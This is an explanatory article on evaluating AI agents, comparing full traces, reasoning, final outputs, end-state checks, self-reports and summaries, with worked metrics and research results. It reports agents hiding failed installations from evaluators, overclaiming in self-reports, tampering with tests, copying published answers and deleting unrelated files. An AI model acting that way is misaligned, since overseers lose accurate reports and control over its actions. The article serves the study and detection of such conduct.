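# Judging AI agents by full action traces, final outputs, summaries or self-reports

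## What can an evaluator of an AI agent look at?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and reading their results. A tool is any program that the model can start by writing a request in a set format, such as a web search, a database query or a payment. Businesses use agents to repair software, answer customers and gather research. A judge, which may be a person or another language model, decides whether the work was good, usually from records of the agent's run. These records come from different sources and leave out different things, so a run can look faultless in one and plainly wrong in another.

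An AI agent runs in a loop. A language model only produces text, so ordinary software, called the scaffold or harness, has to act on what it writes. The scaffold sends the model the task, some standing instructions and a list of tools. The model writes a passage that may contain a tool call. The scaffold carries out any call and adds the result, or the error message, to the text the model reads next. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, note that such loops range from a handful of calls to thousands of steps. The loop ends when the agent submits its answer or reaches a limit on steps, time or cost.

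### The records of a refund

A refund request at a simulated support desk illustrates how the records differ. Mohammadi (2026) built the desk for an experiment on judges in *trajectory-judge*. Under a written procedure, the agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the item's refund policy, confirm with an eligibility tool that the order qualifies, refund exactly the authorised amount and reply. If the order does not qualify, the agent must pass the case on instead of paying.

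Suppose the order cost 80 euros and qualifies for a full refund. A correct run makes six calls. In the faulty run, the agent skips the eligibility check but still refunds the 80 euros. The payment tool allows this because Mohammadi gave it no eligibility test, reasoning that a real payment interface wouldn't have one either. The customer receives the correct amount, so this is a silent fault, meaning a wrong step that leaves the required result intact. It matters because the next order may fall outside the refund window, and an agent that habitually skips the check would refund that one too.

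| Record | Who writes it | Correct run | Run without the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | the scaffold | six calls, with an eligibility result before the payment | five calls, no eligibility result |
| Reasoning text | the agent | a plan that includes the check | perhaps a reason for skipping it, perhaps nothing |
| Final output | the agent | a reply announcing a refund of 80 euros | the same reply |
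| End state | the tools, as they run | a refund of 80 euros on the order | the same refund |
| Self-report | the agent | "I confirmed eligibility and paid" (true) | the same sentence (false), or a true one that leaves the check out |
| Summary | another model | an account that mentions the check | an account in which the gap may or may not be visible |

The trace is the ordered record of the agent's actions and the results its tools returned. It is valuable as evidence because the scaffold (the software that runs the agent) records the calls the agent chooses to make, so the agent cannot add an eligibility check to the log by claiming to have made one. This holds only if the agent cannot alter the log. The trace also includes only what the scaffold captures. Kirgis and colleagues warn that reconstructing what the agent had in front of it can take work, because instructions often come partly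 from the benchmark (the set of test tasks), partly from the scaffold and partly from the company that supplies the model.

Even with a complete trace, a judge must know the procedure to notice that a check is missing. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, includes an invented grading scheme for a refund agent that requires three tool calls: one to verify identity, one to pay no more than about 100 dollars, and one to send a confirmation. An agent that made all three calls but skipped an eligibility check would meet that requirement.

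Papers also call the trace a trajectory, transcript or log, and many, including Anthropic's guide, count the agent's reasoning as part of it. The reasoning text, or chain of thought, is what the agent writes while deciding what to do. It needs a separate name because the agent composes it. In the refund run, it might include a line such as "the order is recent, so I can pay directly", which would explain the omission when the calls alone could not. It might also contain nothing about the omission.

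Outside evaluators often cannot get the text of a model's reasoning. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) lists reasoning among the items that logs contain only for some models and set-ups. OpenAI does not expose raw reasoning through its programming interface and offers an optional summary instead, according to *Reasoning models*, its developer guide covering models up to GPT-5.5. Anthropic likewise returns a summary of its Claude models' reasoning, and on many models returns no reasoning text unless the developer asks for it. Anthropic stated in its documentation on "extended thinking" that a different model from the one doing the work writes this summary.

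The final output is the reply or files the agent delivers. The end state is the condition of the environment after the run. For a coding agent the two overlap, since the delivered files are part of the environment. For a support agent, the reply may not match the end state. In an example from Anthropic's guide, an agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the database contains a reservation. A judge that checks the database will catch a refund of the wrong amount even when the reply gives the right one. It will not catch the skipped eligibility check unless the company's eligibility tool leaves its own entry in the database.

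A self-report is the agent's account of what it did and achieved. It is often part of the final output, as when a coding agent hands over a patch with a note that all tests pass. An overclaim is a statement in a self-report that the agent's trace contradicts. The faulty refund run need not contain an overclaim, because "I have refunded 80 euros" is true in both runs. A judge could verify that statement and still miss the fault.

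Finally, a summary is an account of the trace written by a model that did not do the work. It saves reading time when a run has a thousand steps, but it can easily obscure what the agent failed to do. For example, "reviewed the policy and issued the refund" accurately describes the faulty run, in which the agent skipped the eligibility check, but many readers would assume the check was done.

### What the judgement is for

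The end state is a natural place to look when measuring whether an agent can do a job. For example, an evaluator can check whether a refund went through for the right amount. In its guide, Anthropic advises developers that grading what an agent produced is often better than grading the path it took, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers did not foresee.

That advice assumes the test is sound, and evaluators sometimes need the traces to find out whether it is. Kirgis and colleagues examined the logs of 13 models on τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline customers, and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of its 50 tasks. When they dropped those tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent could be expected to solve five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Some rise was inevitable because they had begun their search among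 tasks that nearly every agent failed. But they also checked each task by hand, which makes it credible that the original score understated the agents' ability. Scores can also be too high, for instance when a coding agent copies the repair from the project's version history.

Evaluators need different evidence to catch bad conduct than to test ability. The agent in the refund run would pass a test of ability, but it broke a rule, and the trace is the record that reliably shows the violation. Kirgis and colleagues describe a harder case, in which one agent considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly, while another never considers it. Their results are identical, so an evaluator may need the reasoning text to tell them apart.

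Which errors are acceptable also depends on the evaluator's goal. To find a rare and serious act, such as a coding agent deleting a database, Kirgis and colleagues would design the search to miss as little as possible, because a person can check the few flagged runs by hand. An analyst who wants to know whether a recurring behavior causes failures has to limit both missed cases and false alarms.

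The remaining purpose is training, where developers use the judgement to change the agent. A high mark makes similar runs more likely. Outcome feedback is a training signal based on a run's result, and process feedback is one based on the steps that led to it. Outcome feedback gives both refund runs the same mark, so it doesn't reward the agent for making the check, and the agent may learn to drop it if shorter runs are cheaper. Process feedback can penalise the omission. *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025), a review of agents that evaluate other agents, suggests step-by-step critiques as a source of such signals. But a judge of steps may also penalise a legitimate route that its instructions did not anticipate. The agent then learns from a mistake that would only have produced a wrong score in a benchmark.

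### Measuring the judge

Researchers test a judge on runs whose faults they already know. In a hypothetical set of 100 runs, 20 contain a fault and 80 are clean. Judge A flags 15 of the faulty runs and 8 of the clean ones.

Recall is the share of faulty runs that the judge flags, in this case 15 of 20, or 0.75. The false alarm rate is the share of clean runs that it flags, 8 of 80, or 0.10. Precision is the share of flags that are correct: 15 of 23, or 0.65. F1 combines precision and recall in one number, their harmonic mean, which is low whenever either of them is low:

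F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.70

Balanced accuracy is the average of the judge's success on the two kinds of run. Judge A is right on 75% of the faulty runs and 90% of the clean ones, so its balanced accuracy is 0.83. Cohen's kappa measures how far two sets of verdicts agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

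Judge A's verdicts are correct on 87 of the 100 runs. A judge that flagged 23% of runs at random would be correct on about 66%, so kappa is (0.87 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66), or 0.62.

If a coin flip replaced Judge A, it would flag about half of all runs without reading them, including about 10 of the 20 faulty runs. Its recall would be about 0.50, and a reader who saw only that figure might think it had detected half of the faults, when it had detected none. The false alarm rate would also be about 0.50, because the coin would flag about 40 of the 80 clean runs, which shows that it can't distinguish faulty runs from clean ones. A judge that flagged every run would have perfect recall, also without detecting any faults.

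| Measure | Judge A, 20% of runs faulty | Judge A, 5% faulty | Coin, 20% faulty | Flags everything, 20% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| False alarm rate | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Precision | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| F1 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |

Precision, F1 and kappa all drop when faults become rarer, even though Judge A has not changed. F1 also rises when faults are more common, so on a test set with 75 faulty runs in 100, the judge that flags everything would get a respectable-looking 0.86. Researchers who plant faults often end up with such test sets, and their F1 scores do not apply to ordinary traffic.

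Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, therefore recommend balanced accuracy for choosing between judges. It carries the same information as Youden's J, which is recall minus the false alarm rate and equals zero for guessing. Their argument starts from the use of a judge to compare models. If a share x of a model's runs is faulty, the judge will flag a share

y = recall × x + false alarm rate × (1 − x)

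and a true difference between two models therefore shrinks by the factor J. For Judge A, J is 0.65. Two agents with true fault rates of 10% and 30% would appear to have rates of 16.5% and 29.5%, so a gap of 20 points becomes one of 13.

One of their cases compares a judge with a recall of 0.76 and a false alarm rate of 0.15 to a more cautious judge with a recall of 0.57 and a false alarm rate of 0.08. F1 is higher for the cautious judge, and balanced accuracy is higher for the other. For comparing models, their choice follows from the formula. A team that must investigate every flag by hand might still prefer the cautious judge, because its precision was 0.41, compared with 0.32 for the other judge.

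Collot and colleagues also object to kappa because it measures consistency between two raters, and they think a judge should be scored on whether it is correct. This objection holds where the correct answer is known. For qualities such as tone or harmfulness, on which people often differ, Dubois and colleagues recommend using several human raters and measuring their agreement.

Even J can overstate how well a judge detects faults if the faulty runs come from a kind of task that the judge often flags anyway. Suppose all 20 faulty runs concern orders with a restocking fee, and the judge flags 14 of them. It also flags 14 of the 20 clean runs on those same orders, but only 6 of the 60 clean runs on other orders. The judge is responding only to the restocking fee, yet its recall is 0.70 and its false alarm rate is 20 in 80, or 0.25, so J is 0.45.

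Paired discrimination removes this error. It is the share of faulty runs that a judge flags minus the share it flags among the same runs without the faults. In this example it is 0.70 − 0.70, or zero. To calculate it, researchers need both versions of each run, which they usually have only when they plant faults in correct runs.

The two refund runs are such a pair. A judge that reads only the customer's request and the agent's reply sees the same text in both cases. As Mohammadi points out, it can be expected to flag faulty runs exactly as often as their clean counterparts, whatever its recall.

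## When should seeing more of the record improve a judgement?

No judge, however capable, can tell the two refund runs apart from the request and the reply alone. The proof needs one assumption, which is that the verdict depends on nothing except what the judge reads. Let V be the material the judge reads about a run, and f(V) the probability that it flags a run on seeing that material. For a faulty run and its clean counterpart,

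expected paired discrimination = f(V of the faulty run) − f(V of the clean run)

If the two views are identical, the two terms are equal and their difference is zero. A stronger model, a better prompt or a vote among several judges would change f equally for both runs. Mohammadi observed this directly. A judge set to always pick its most probable next word returned the same verdict, confidence and rationale for both runs in all 151 pairs where the fault left the reply unchanged.

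The argument also limits how well a judge that sees only replies can do on a mixed set of faults. In Mohammadi's set, 200 of the 300 planted faults leave the reply unchanged, so even a perfect judge of replies could discriminate only on the other 100, and its paired discrimination could not exceed about 0.33. That limit depends on the mix of faults Mohammadi chose to plant, and real agents' faults may leave the reply unchanged more or less often. The limit also doesn't apply to a judge that can check other sources, for instance by querying the refund database.

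### What an ideal judge gains

A judge sometimes needs more of the record, but does more of it always help? The statistician David Blackwell answered this question for an ideal judge in the early 1950s. His theorem treats a record as an experiment, in which the truth about the run (in the simplest case, whether it is faulty or clean) determines the probability of each possible content of the record. One record is more informative than another if a judge can expect to do at least as well with it, whatever the judge believed beforehand and however serious each kind of error is.

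As *Weighted Garbling* (2024) sets out, this holds exactly when the less informative record is a "garbling" of the other. That means someone could produce it from the more informative record by dropping detail or adding noise, without going back to the run. Kosenko (2021) writes the relation as

B = ΓA

Here A and B give the probabilities of what each record contains, given the truth, and Γ gives the probabilities of turning each of the first record's possible contents into each of the second's.

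One direction of the theorem holds because a judge who has A can produce B privately and then decide as a holder of B would, so having A cannot make the judge's expected result worse. This is guaranteed only on average, and extra evidence can still mislead an ideal judge in a particular case. For two-way questions such as faulty or clean, *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) showed that comparing two records reduces to comparing the two kinds of error. The more informative record allows recall at least as high as the other record does at every false alarm rate.

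A summary written from the trace alone can lose information about the run but can't add any, a principle known as the data-processing inequality. Suppose the trace always shows whether the agent made the eligibility check. A summariser mentions the check in 80% of its summaries of runs where the agent made it and, by mistake, in 10% of its summaries of runs where the agent didn't. A judge that flags every summary without a mention has a recall of 0.90 and a false alarm rate of 0.20, so its J (recall minus false alarm rate) is 0.70. An ideal reader of the trace would have a J of 1. Better instructions to the judge can't close that gap, because the missing information isn't in the summary. The principle doesn't apply if the summariser also uses other sources, such as the delivered files.

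Many pairs of records cannot be ranked, as *Weighted Garbling* notes. A payment tool might return "refund issued" just before the database fails to save the refund. The end state would show that failure and the trace would not, but only the trace would show that the agent skipped a check. Neither record is a garbling of the other, so which is more useful depends on the errors the evaluator cares about. An ideal judge would do at least as well with both records as with either one alone.

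### A judge with limited attention

Blackwell's judge reads everything without error and knows how likely each kind of run is to produce each record. Real judges tire, skim and misread. Consider a judge that examines every step separately, recognises a faulty step 90% of the time, mistakes a sound step for a faulty one 1% of the time, and flags a run if any step looks wrong. On runs of n steps with at most one fault,

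J = (0.90 − 0.01) × 0.99^(n − 1)

For a refund run of six steps, J (recall minus the false alarm rate) is 0.85. For a run of 100 steps, recall rises to 0.96, but the false alarm rate rises to 0.63, so J falls to 0.33. If this judge still reached a J of 0.70 from a summary of the long run, it would do better with the summary than with the full trace.

That result is consistent with the theorem. The judge acts on its own imperfect reading of the trace, and both that reading and the summary are garblings of the trace. Blackwell's order may not rank two garblings of the same trace, so the choice between them depends on whether the judge loses more relevant information in reading the trace than the summariser does in condensing it.

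In Mohammadi's experiment, the extra material was useless to one judge, a model with 8 billion parameters. It read every step but flagged all 100 clean runs along with nearly all the faulty ones, for a paired discrimination of −0.01. Instructions also matter. On faults that left the reply unchanged, a larger model that read full traces reached 0.69 when asked only about the reply and 1.00 when told to check each step. These results cover only two models at one simulated desk, but they show that a judge can have access to a trace without making good use of it.

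### An agent that adapts to the judge

Blackwell's theorem also assumes that the runs are fixed, but in training the agent changes in response to the verdicts. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In RLHF, people compare pairs of runs, a program infers from their choices how much each run is worth, and training pushes the agent towards runs with a high inferred value. Earlier analyses assumed that the people see everything that happened, whereas Lang and colleagues assumed that they see only part of it.

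Let G(s) be the true value of a run s. The evaluator sees an observation of the run, such as a log, and has beliefs about which runs could have produced it. To the evaluator, the run is worth

G_obs(s) = the average of G over the runs that might lie behind the observation, weighted by the evaluator's beliefs

The evaluator tends to choose the run with the higher G_obs. Standard RLHF treats the choice as if it rested on G. Provided that a given state always produces the same observation, the best agent by the standards of RLHF is the one that maximises J_obs, the average of G_obs over its runs, when the evaluator wants it to maximise J, the average of G. (This J has nothing to do with Youden's J above.)

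In one of their examples, an agent installs graphics drivers and may then install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics cards. Installing the drivers earns 1 point, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. If the agent hides a failure by suppressing error messages, it loses another point because the evaluator dislikes concealment. The log then mentions only the drivers, just as it would if the agent had stopped after installing them.

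Suppose the installation succeeds half the time, and an evaluator who sees nothing about CUDA in the log thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent hid a failure. That run is worth 1 if the agent stopped and 1 − 5 − 1 = −5 if it hid a failure, so the evaluator values it at −2. A run whose log shows the failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4. Hiding a failure therefore makes the run look 2 points better, although it makes the run 1 point worse.

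| What the agent does after the drivers | True average value, J | Apparent average value, J_obs | Average overestimate | Average underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installs CUDA, logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Installs CUDA, hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | 0 | 3.0 |

With these rewards, RLHF selects the agent that hides errors whenever the evaluator's suspicion is below 5/6, or about 83%. When Lang and colleagues trained agents with a simulated evaluator, the switch from hiding errors to logging them honestly came exactly at the threshold the formula predicted.

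A suspicion of 50% is far too low for this agent, which always attempts the installation and so leaves such a log only after a hidden failure. Lang and colleagues show that an evaluator who knew exactly how the agent behaves, and reasoned perfectly, would make no error on average, and J_obs would equal J. The two can differ when the evaluator's beliefs do not match the agent that training has produced.

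They define two kinds of failure by comparing the trained agent with a reference, here the agent that is truly best. Deceptive inflation occurs when the trained agent has a higher average overestimate than the reference and also looks better. The agent that hides errors meets both conditions. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive. Overjustification occurs when the trained agent has a lower average underestimate than the reference and is truly worse. It gives up real value to correct the evaluator's low opinion.

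Overjustification occurs, for example, if the installation succeeds only 10% of the time and the evaluator's suspicion rises to 90%. The best agent now stops after the drivers and earns 1 point, but the evaluator values its log at 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −4.4. Attempting the installation with full logging is worth −2.5, and the evaluator values it correctly, so RLHF selects that behaviour instead. Making the evaluator more suspicious therefore does not always help, because it can lead the agent to make an attempt that will probably fail just to show that it is hiding nothing.

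Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of the two failures must appear whenever the agent that looks best is not truly best and the truly best agent does not look best. They again assume that each state always produces the same observation. The proof follows from an identity. On every run, the apparent value minus the true value equals the overestimate minus the underestimate, and averaging over runs gives

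J_obs = J + average overestimate − average underestimate

Replacing the truly best agent with the best-looking one raises the apparent score, J_obs, and lowers the true score, J. The difference J_obs − J equals the overestimate minus the underestimate, so the overestimate must have risen, the underestimate must have fallen, or both. A rise in the overestimate is called deceptive inflation, and a fall in the underestimate is called overjustification.

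A developer can sometimes repair the feedback by accounting for the evaluator's blind spots. If the program is given what the evaluator believes on seeing each log, it can look for true values that would explain the evaluator's choices. This works when only one set of values fits, apart from a constant added to every run. It fails when the program can raise the value of one run and lower that of another without changing the evaluator's average value for any log. In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. The program can infer only the average value of those two runs from the choices, so it may overvalue the one with suppression.

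In a second example, the agent installs Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work, and the log shows nothing when NumPy installs correctly. Other runs already determine the value of stopping after Python, so the evaluator's choices also determine the value of installing NumPy successfully, and the repair works.

Across four settings of these two examples, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while the version that modelled the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, since their theory predicted that the feedback would remain ambiguous there. They also prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs do little harm when no ambiguity remains. These experiments used a simulated evaluator whose beliefs were known exactly, but in practice a developer would have to learn what each evaluator infers from a missing line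 in a log.

Lang and colleagues construct a case in which the best of three actions leads to the same observation as another action, and no pattern of choices by the evaluator can lead standard RLHF to the best one. This is the identical-view argument applied to training. Showing the evaluator more of the record helps here because the evaluator can then distinguish runs that used to look alike. If the evaluator could see suppressed errors in the log, they would value a hidden failure at −5, and the agent would no longer gain by hiding it.

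Their model also assumes that observations depend only on the state of the environment. When the evaluator relies on a self-report, however, the agent can also raise J_obs simply by stating that the installation succeeded.

### Paying for results when effort is hidden

Economists studied a similar problem in employment contracts decades earlier. An employer pays a worker whose effort she cannot see. In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmstrom (1979) argued that she should base pay on a further signal as well as the result whenever the signal contains information about the worker's effort that the result does not. This is called the informativeness principle. In Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb's version, a signal has value if and only if it affects the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is under different levels of effort.

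The eligibility result in the refund trace meets this condition because two runs that issue the same refund can have different eligibility results. A line in the reply that only repeats the amount refunded does not meet it.

Holmstrom illustrates what is lost by seeing only results with a repairman whose effort determines how long a machine runs, on average, before it breaks down. If the owner could observe his effort, she would pay a fixed sum for the right amount of it. When she can observe only the running time, she has to make his pay depend partly on luck. He dislikes that risk, and under the best available contract he puts in half as much effort as he would if she could observe it.

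Some of the principle's assumptions fit AI agents better than others. It assumes that the principal can commit to a rule for pay, which a developer can do by writing the reward into the training program. It also assumes that effort is a disadvantage to the agent. A language model doesn't get tired, but if training penalises long runs, a check that adds a step lowers its reward.

The agent must also be averse to risk, and the analogy with AI agents is poor here because training usually maximises average reward regardless of its spread. Harris and Raviv (1979) found no gain from monitoring a risk-neutral agent, because a contract can make the agent bear the full consequences of its actions. This works only if the measured result includes those consequences. A result recorded as a correct refund leaves out the danger that the same habit creates for later orders. The economic case for looking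 at an AI agent's steps therefore rests mainly on what the measured result omits.

### When observing actions makes them worse

Holmstrom's principal can commit in advance to how she will use what she sees. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Prat (2005) studied an employer who cannot do this, and an expert who cares only about her opinion of his ability. The employer always sees whether the expert's decision succeeded, and Prat asked whether she should also see what he decided.

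In Prat's example, the world is equally likely to be in state 0 or state 1, and the expert succeeds if he chooses the matching action. He is equally likely to be good or bad and doesn't know which. He receives a private signal about the state. A bad expert's signal is a coin flip, while a good expert's signal is always right in state 1 but is a coin flip in state 0. An expert whose signal points to state 1 is therefore 60% likely to be good, compared with 33% if it points to state 0.

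Suppose first that the employer sees only success or failure. If the expert follows his information, the employer thinks he is good with probability 3/5 after a success and 1/3 after a failure. (Prat prints 2/5 for the second figure, but his assumptions give 1/3, and the argument is the same with either.) The expert wants to succeed, so he follows his information and is right 5/8 of the time.

If the employer also sees the action and expects the expert to follow his information, choosing action 1 gives him a reputation of 2/3 in state 1 and 1/2 in state 0. Choosing action 0 gives him a reputation of 0 in state 1 and 1/2 in state 0. Action 1 is never worse for his reputation, so he would choose it even when his information pointed the other way. Prat shows that there is then no equilibrium in which the action reflects what the expert knows. The success rate drops to 1/2, and the employer learns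 nothing about the expert's ability.

This happens only when one kind of information is much stronger evidence of high ability than the other. If the good expert also recognised state 0 at least three-quarters of the time, revealing the action would do no harm, and the employer would learn more about him. Prat also shows that the employer may want to promise in advance not to look at the expert's action, even though she always gains by looking once he has acted.

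The counterpart in AI training is a judge that rewards steps because they look like what a competent agent would do. Training on these judgements gives an agent a reason to take the expected route even when a tool result points to a better one. Developers create the same pressure when they use these judgements to choose between models.

Two of Prat's assumptions fit AI agents less well. First, his employer sees the action but not the information behind it, whereas a trace contains the tool results that the agent read. A judge can therefore check whether the evidence justified an unusual step, which weakens the motive to conform, although how the model interpreted that evidence may remain hidden. Second, Prat's employer finds it hard to keep a promise to judge by results alone, but developers can record every trace, base the training reward only on results, and use the traces only to audit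 the finished agent. Training then no longer penalises skipped checks, and the separation fails if developers later use the audit findings to select models.

Prat's last result is that the employer can safely see more of the expert's action when she is more likely to observe its consequences, because only the prospect of a visible failure deters the expert from conforming. By the same reasoning, an AI agent has most to gain from conventional-looking steps when its judge reads the trace but never checks whether the work succeeded.

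## What goes unseen when only the final output is judged?

Judging an agent only by its results removes any reward for steps that merely look competent. Evaluators use the term "outcome evaluation" for two methods. In one, a person or a model reads what the agent delivered, such as a reply to a customer or a report. In the other, a program inspects the end state, for example by comparing a database with the records that a correct run would have left. Each method catches faults that the other misses, and both miss some faults.

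### Reading the reply and checking the end state

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) defines a false success as a run in which the agent claims to have completed a task but the state check fails, for example because the agent announced a refund and never made it. The paper contrasts this with corrupt success, in which the state check passes but the agent broke the procedure, for example by issuing a refund without checking eligibility. No run can be both, because the definitions require opposite results from the state check. An evaluator that uses only a sound state check will therefore catch every false success but miss every corrupt success.

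State checks also don't cover what the agent told the customer. If the agent refunds the right amount but wrongly says that the shop accepts only one return a year, the database is correct but the customer is misinformed. A reader who knows the shop's policy could catch the error. Readers can also notice poor quality that automated tests miss. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, of code changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of those changes.

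| Fault | Reading the reply or deliverable | Checking the end state by program |
|---|---|---|
| The agent announces a refund it never made | Misses it | Catches it |
| The refund is right, but the agent invents a rule | Catches it if the reader knows the policy | Misses it |
| The code passes its tests but is hard to maintain | Catches it if the reader is an expert | Misses it |
| The agent deletes an unrelated file | Misses it unless the agent mentions it | Catches it only if the program looks at that file |
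| The agent skips the eligibility check on a valid refund | Misses it | Misses it unless the check leaves its own record |
| The agent copies a published answer | Usually misses it | Misses it |

### How reliable are state checks?

Within their limits, state checks can be very accurate. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications, each with a program that reads the application's files, settings or internal data after the run. In a sample of 120 runs, these programs matched human annotators' verdicts on 113, while a model judge matched them on 95. The model judge looked beyond the final output, reading the agent's reasoning and actions, picking out the steps that seemed most relevant, and then examining screenshots of them.

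The judge's mistakes often came from details that barely show on a screen. For example, an agent might type two entries into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, which looks almost right in a screenshot but is wrong in the file. A trace of clicks and screenshots may not contain the end state, so a judge can read a long trace and still lack the information needed to tell whether the agent succeeded.

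The experiment favoured the programs in two ways. Wei and colleagues left out 17 benchmark tasks that a program could not fully check, such as those that depended on whether an arrow in a diagram visibly joined two boxes. They also repaired the programs beforehand. The programs and a model evaluator disagreed on 159 of 450 practice runs, and the program was wrong in 76 of these. An automated procedure fixed 68 of the 76, which raised the programs' agreement with people on the 120 test runs from 85.2% to 94.1%. Even the unrepaired programs did better than the model judge's 79%, but a model that read the runs helped find the programs' errors.

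State checks that haven't been repaired in this way can reject good work. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two models read every trace, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them. Dong and colleagues concluded that 15.3% of the failing verdicts were wrong, either because the agent had succeeded or because the task was impossible. In OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the state checks had rejected valid solutions in 8 of 57 runs, typically because the agent had solved the task in a way the program did not recognise. In WorkArena, which checks records in business software, the reviewers found no wrong verdicts among 24 runs, although a sample that small is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14%. The audit covered only recorded failures, so it doesn't show how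 often state checks pass bad work.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found evidence of undeserved passes when they assessed ten popular agent benchmarks in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. Seven had grading that did not reliably track success, and seven had tasks that an agent could pass without the intended skill or could fail even with it. In the airline part of τ-Bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark, 38% of tasks involve requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The correct end state for these tasks is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing passes all of them. It scored 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o, a capable model at the time. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of programming jobs, agents could score 100% by tampering with the tests, without completing any jobs.

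Evaluators don't need to read traces to discover that a do-nothing agent scores 38%. Zhu and colleagues recommend testing benchmarks with trivial agents, looking for suspicious patterns in scores, and checking the parts of the environment that should stay the same as well as those that should change. With this last check, a program could catch an agent that completed its task but also deleted an unrelated file.

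Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) withheld traces from the judge in *APEX-Agents* to limit self-preference, a bias that sometimes leads model judges to favour their own work. Their benchmark contains 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law, with short criteria written by professionals, such as whether a figure in the answer is correct. The judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, receives the task, the output, a log of what the agent changed and one criterion at a time. Gemini 3 Flash was also one of the eight models tested, and it came first. When a model judges its own work, a trace presumably gives it far more of its own writing to recognise than a short answer does.

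The judge matched human experts on 98.5% of 747 criterion-level verdicts. It wrongly passed one of the 84 that concerned its own outputs, which is similar to its error rate on other models' outputs. This is good evidence that a judge can grade narrow, factual criteria without the trace. But such criteria leave little room for bias, so the result is weaker evidence that withholding the trace prevented it.

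A separate count of file deletions shows what this design can miss. No task asked for any, yet agents deleted files in 36 of 30,720 runs, 21 of them by GPT-5.2. The judge receives a log of changes, but the log doesn't help if the criteria cover only what a task requires, as they do here, so an agent could delete a file and still earn full marks.

### What traces revealed behind the scores

Kirgis and colleagues argue that a score alone cannot support the conclusions people draw from it. They distinguish threats to internal validity (whether the score reflects the agent's ability), external validity (whether that ability carries over to real work) and safety evaluation (whether the agent worked acceptably).

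Kirgis and colleagues found defects in 25 of the 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline, which threaten internal validity. Nine tasks had an expected solution that contradicted the airline's written policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight contained database or grading errors. A team at Amazon had independently flagged 24 tasks, and the two reviews agreed on 41 of the 50. That agreement supports the finding that the benchmark has many defects, but careful reviewers still disagreed about nearly a fifth of the tasks.

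An agent may also fail for reasons that have little to do with ability. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reviewed 6,390 runs on hacking exercises for *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered its provider's policy filter in 30%. Two agents called a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although their instructions required one in every turn. A pass rate counts all of this as failure. An evaluator who concluded from the pass rate that the agents lacked hacking skills could underestimate what they would do once someone removed the refusals or improved the scaffold.

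Scores that are too high worry evaluators more, because agents can reach the expected result in a way that defeats the purpose of the test. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman describe what the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found when it searched its past evaluation logs in late 2025. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how its designers built it. In "solution contamination", the agent gets the answer from a source it should not use, such as a published walkthrough. In "grader gaming", it satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the intended work, for example by disabling a check in the code so that the tests pass.

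On SWE-bench Verified, a hand-checked version of SWE-bench, 0.1% of logs showed successful contamination and 0.2% showed successful grader gaming. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, 0.3% showed successful contamination. Successful grader gaming reached 4.8% on CAISI's own version of CVE-Bench, where an agent must use a known software flaw to produce a certain effect on a server. The scorer checks only for the effect, and several models produced it by brute force without using the flaw. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how models scanned the logs and staff then confirmed the successful cases by hand. The scan may have missed others, so Hamin and Edelman treat the percentages as lower bounds.

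These rates are low enough that correcting for them would barely change most of the scores, but they are averages over several models. All five cases of grader gaming on SWE-bench Verified came from one model, OpenAI's o4-mini, and made up 1% of its 498 tasks. Shortcuts can therefore distort a close comparison between two models more than the average. CAISI's *Background* to the findings notes that shortcuts also put models that keep to the intention of the task at a disadvantage.

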